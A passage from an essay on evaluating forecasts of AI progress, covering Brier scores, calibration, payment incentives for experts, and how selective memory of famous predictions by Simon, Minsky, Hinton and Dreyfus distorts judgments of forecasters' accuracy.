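|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| All | 40 | 12 | 22 |

The group expected AI to reach 30% of the milestones, but it reached 55%, so they underestimated progress by 25 percentage points. Barkan and colleagues use the same kind of subtraction to measure how overconfident models are about themselves. The Brier score can't show the direction of an error, because it gives the same penalty to a forecast of 10% for something that happens and a forecast of 90% for something that doesn't.

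Good calibration isn't enough either, because someone who gave every one of these milestones a 55% chance would have the right average without knowing which ones AI would reach. It also makes sense to compare forecasters on the same questions, because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, a perfect record at predicting that the sun will rise is unimpressive.

The superforecasters' 10% forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.81 if the Riemann proof counts, but events that good forecasters give a 10% chance should still happen about one time in ten. One forecast is therefore too little to judge them by, and even 40 may be too few if most depend on the same breakthrough.

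Rewards can distort forecasts too. Becker and colleagues paid their experts more for accurate predictions but never let a payment fall below zero. They acknowledge that, because of this minimum, an expert could sometimes expect to earn more by giving a figure they didn't believe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters that could supply better evidence. The panelists forecast, for example, when AI will help to solve a Millennium problem. Their record will become more informative as the outcomes become known, especially on subjects other than mathematics.

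Remembered forecasts are a poor guide to how often forecasters were wrong, because people mostly retell the striking ones, as they do with surprising moves in Go. Hardly anyone quotes a researcher who correctly said in 1965 that machines would not be doing everyone's work by 1985.

People who retell these stories also tend to leave out that Hinton allowed for ten years, that Minsky disputed the quotation attributed to him, and that Dreyfus said he was describing the programs of his day. A sceptic can cite Simon, Minsky and Hinton, and an enthusiast can cite Dreyfus, MATH and the Riemann Hypothesis. Neither list includes the forecasts that were about right, so neither can show how often people were wrong.
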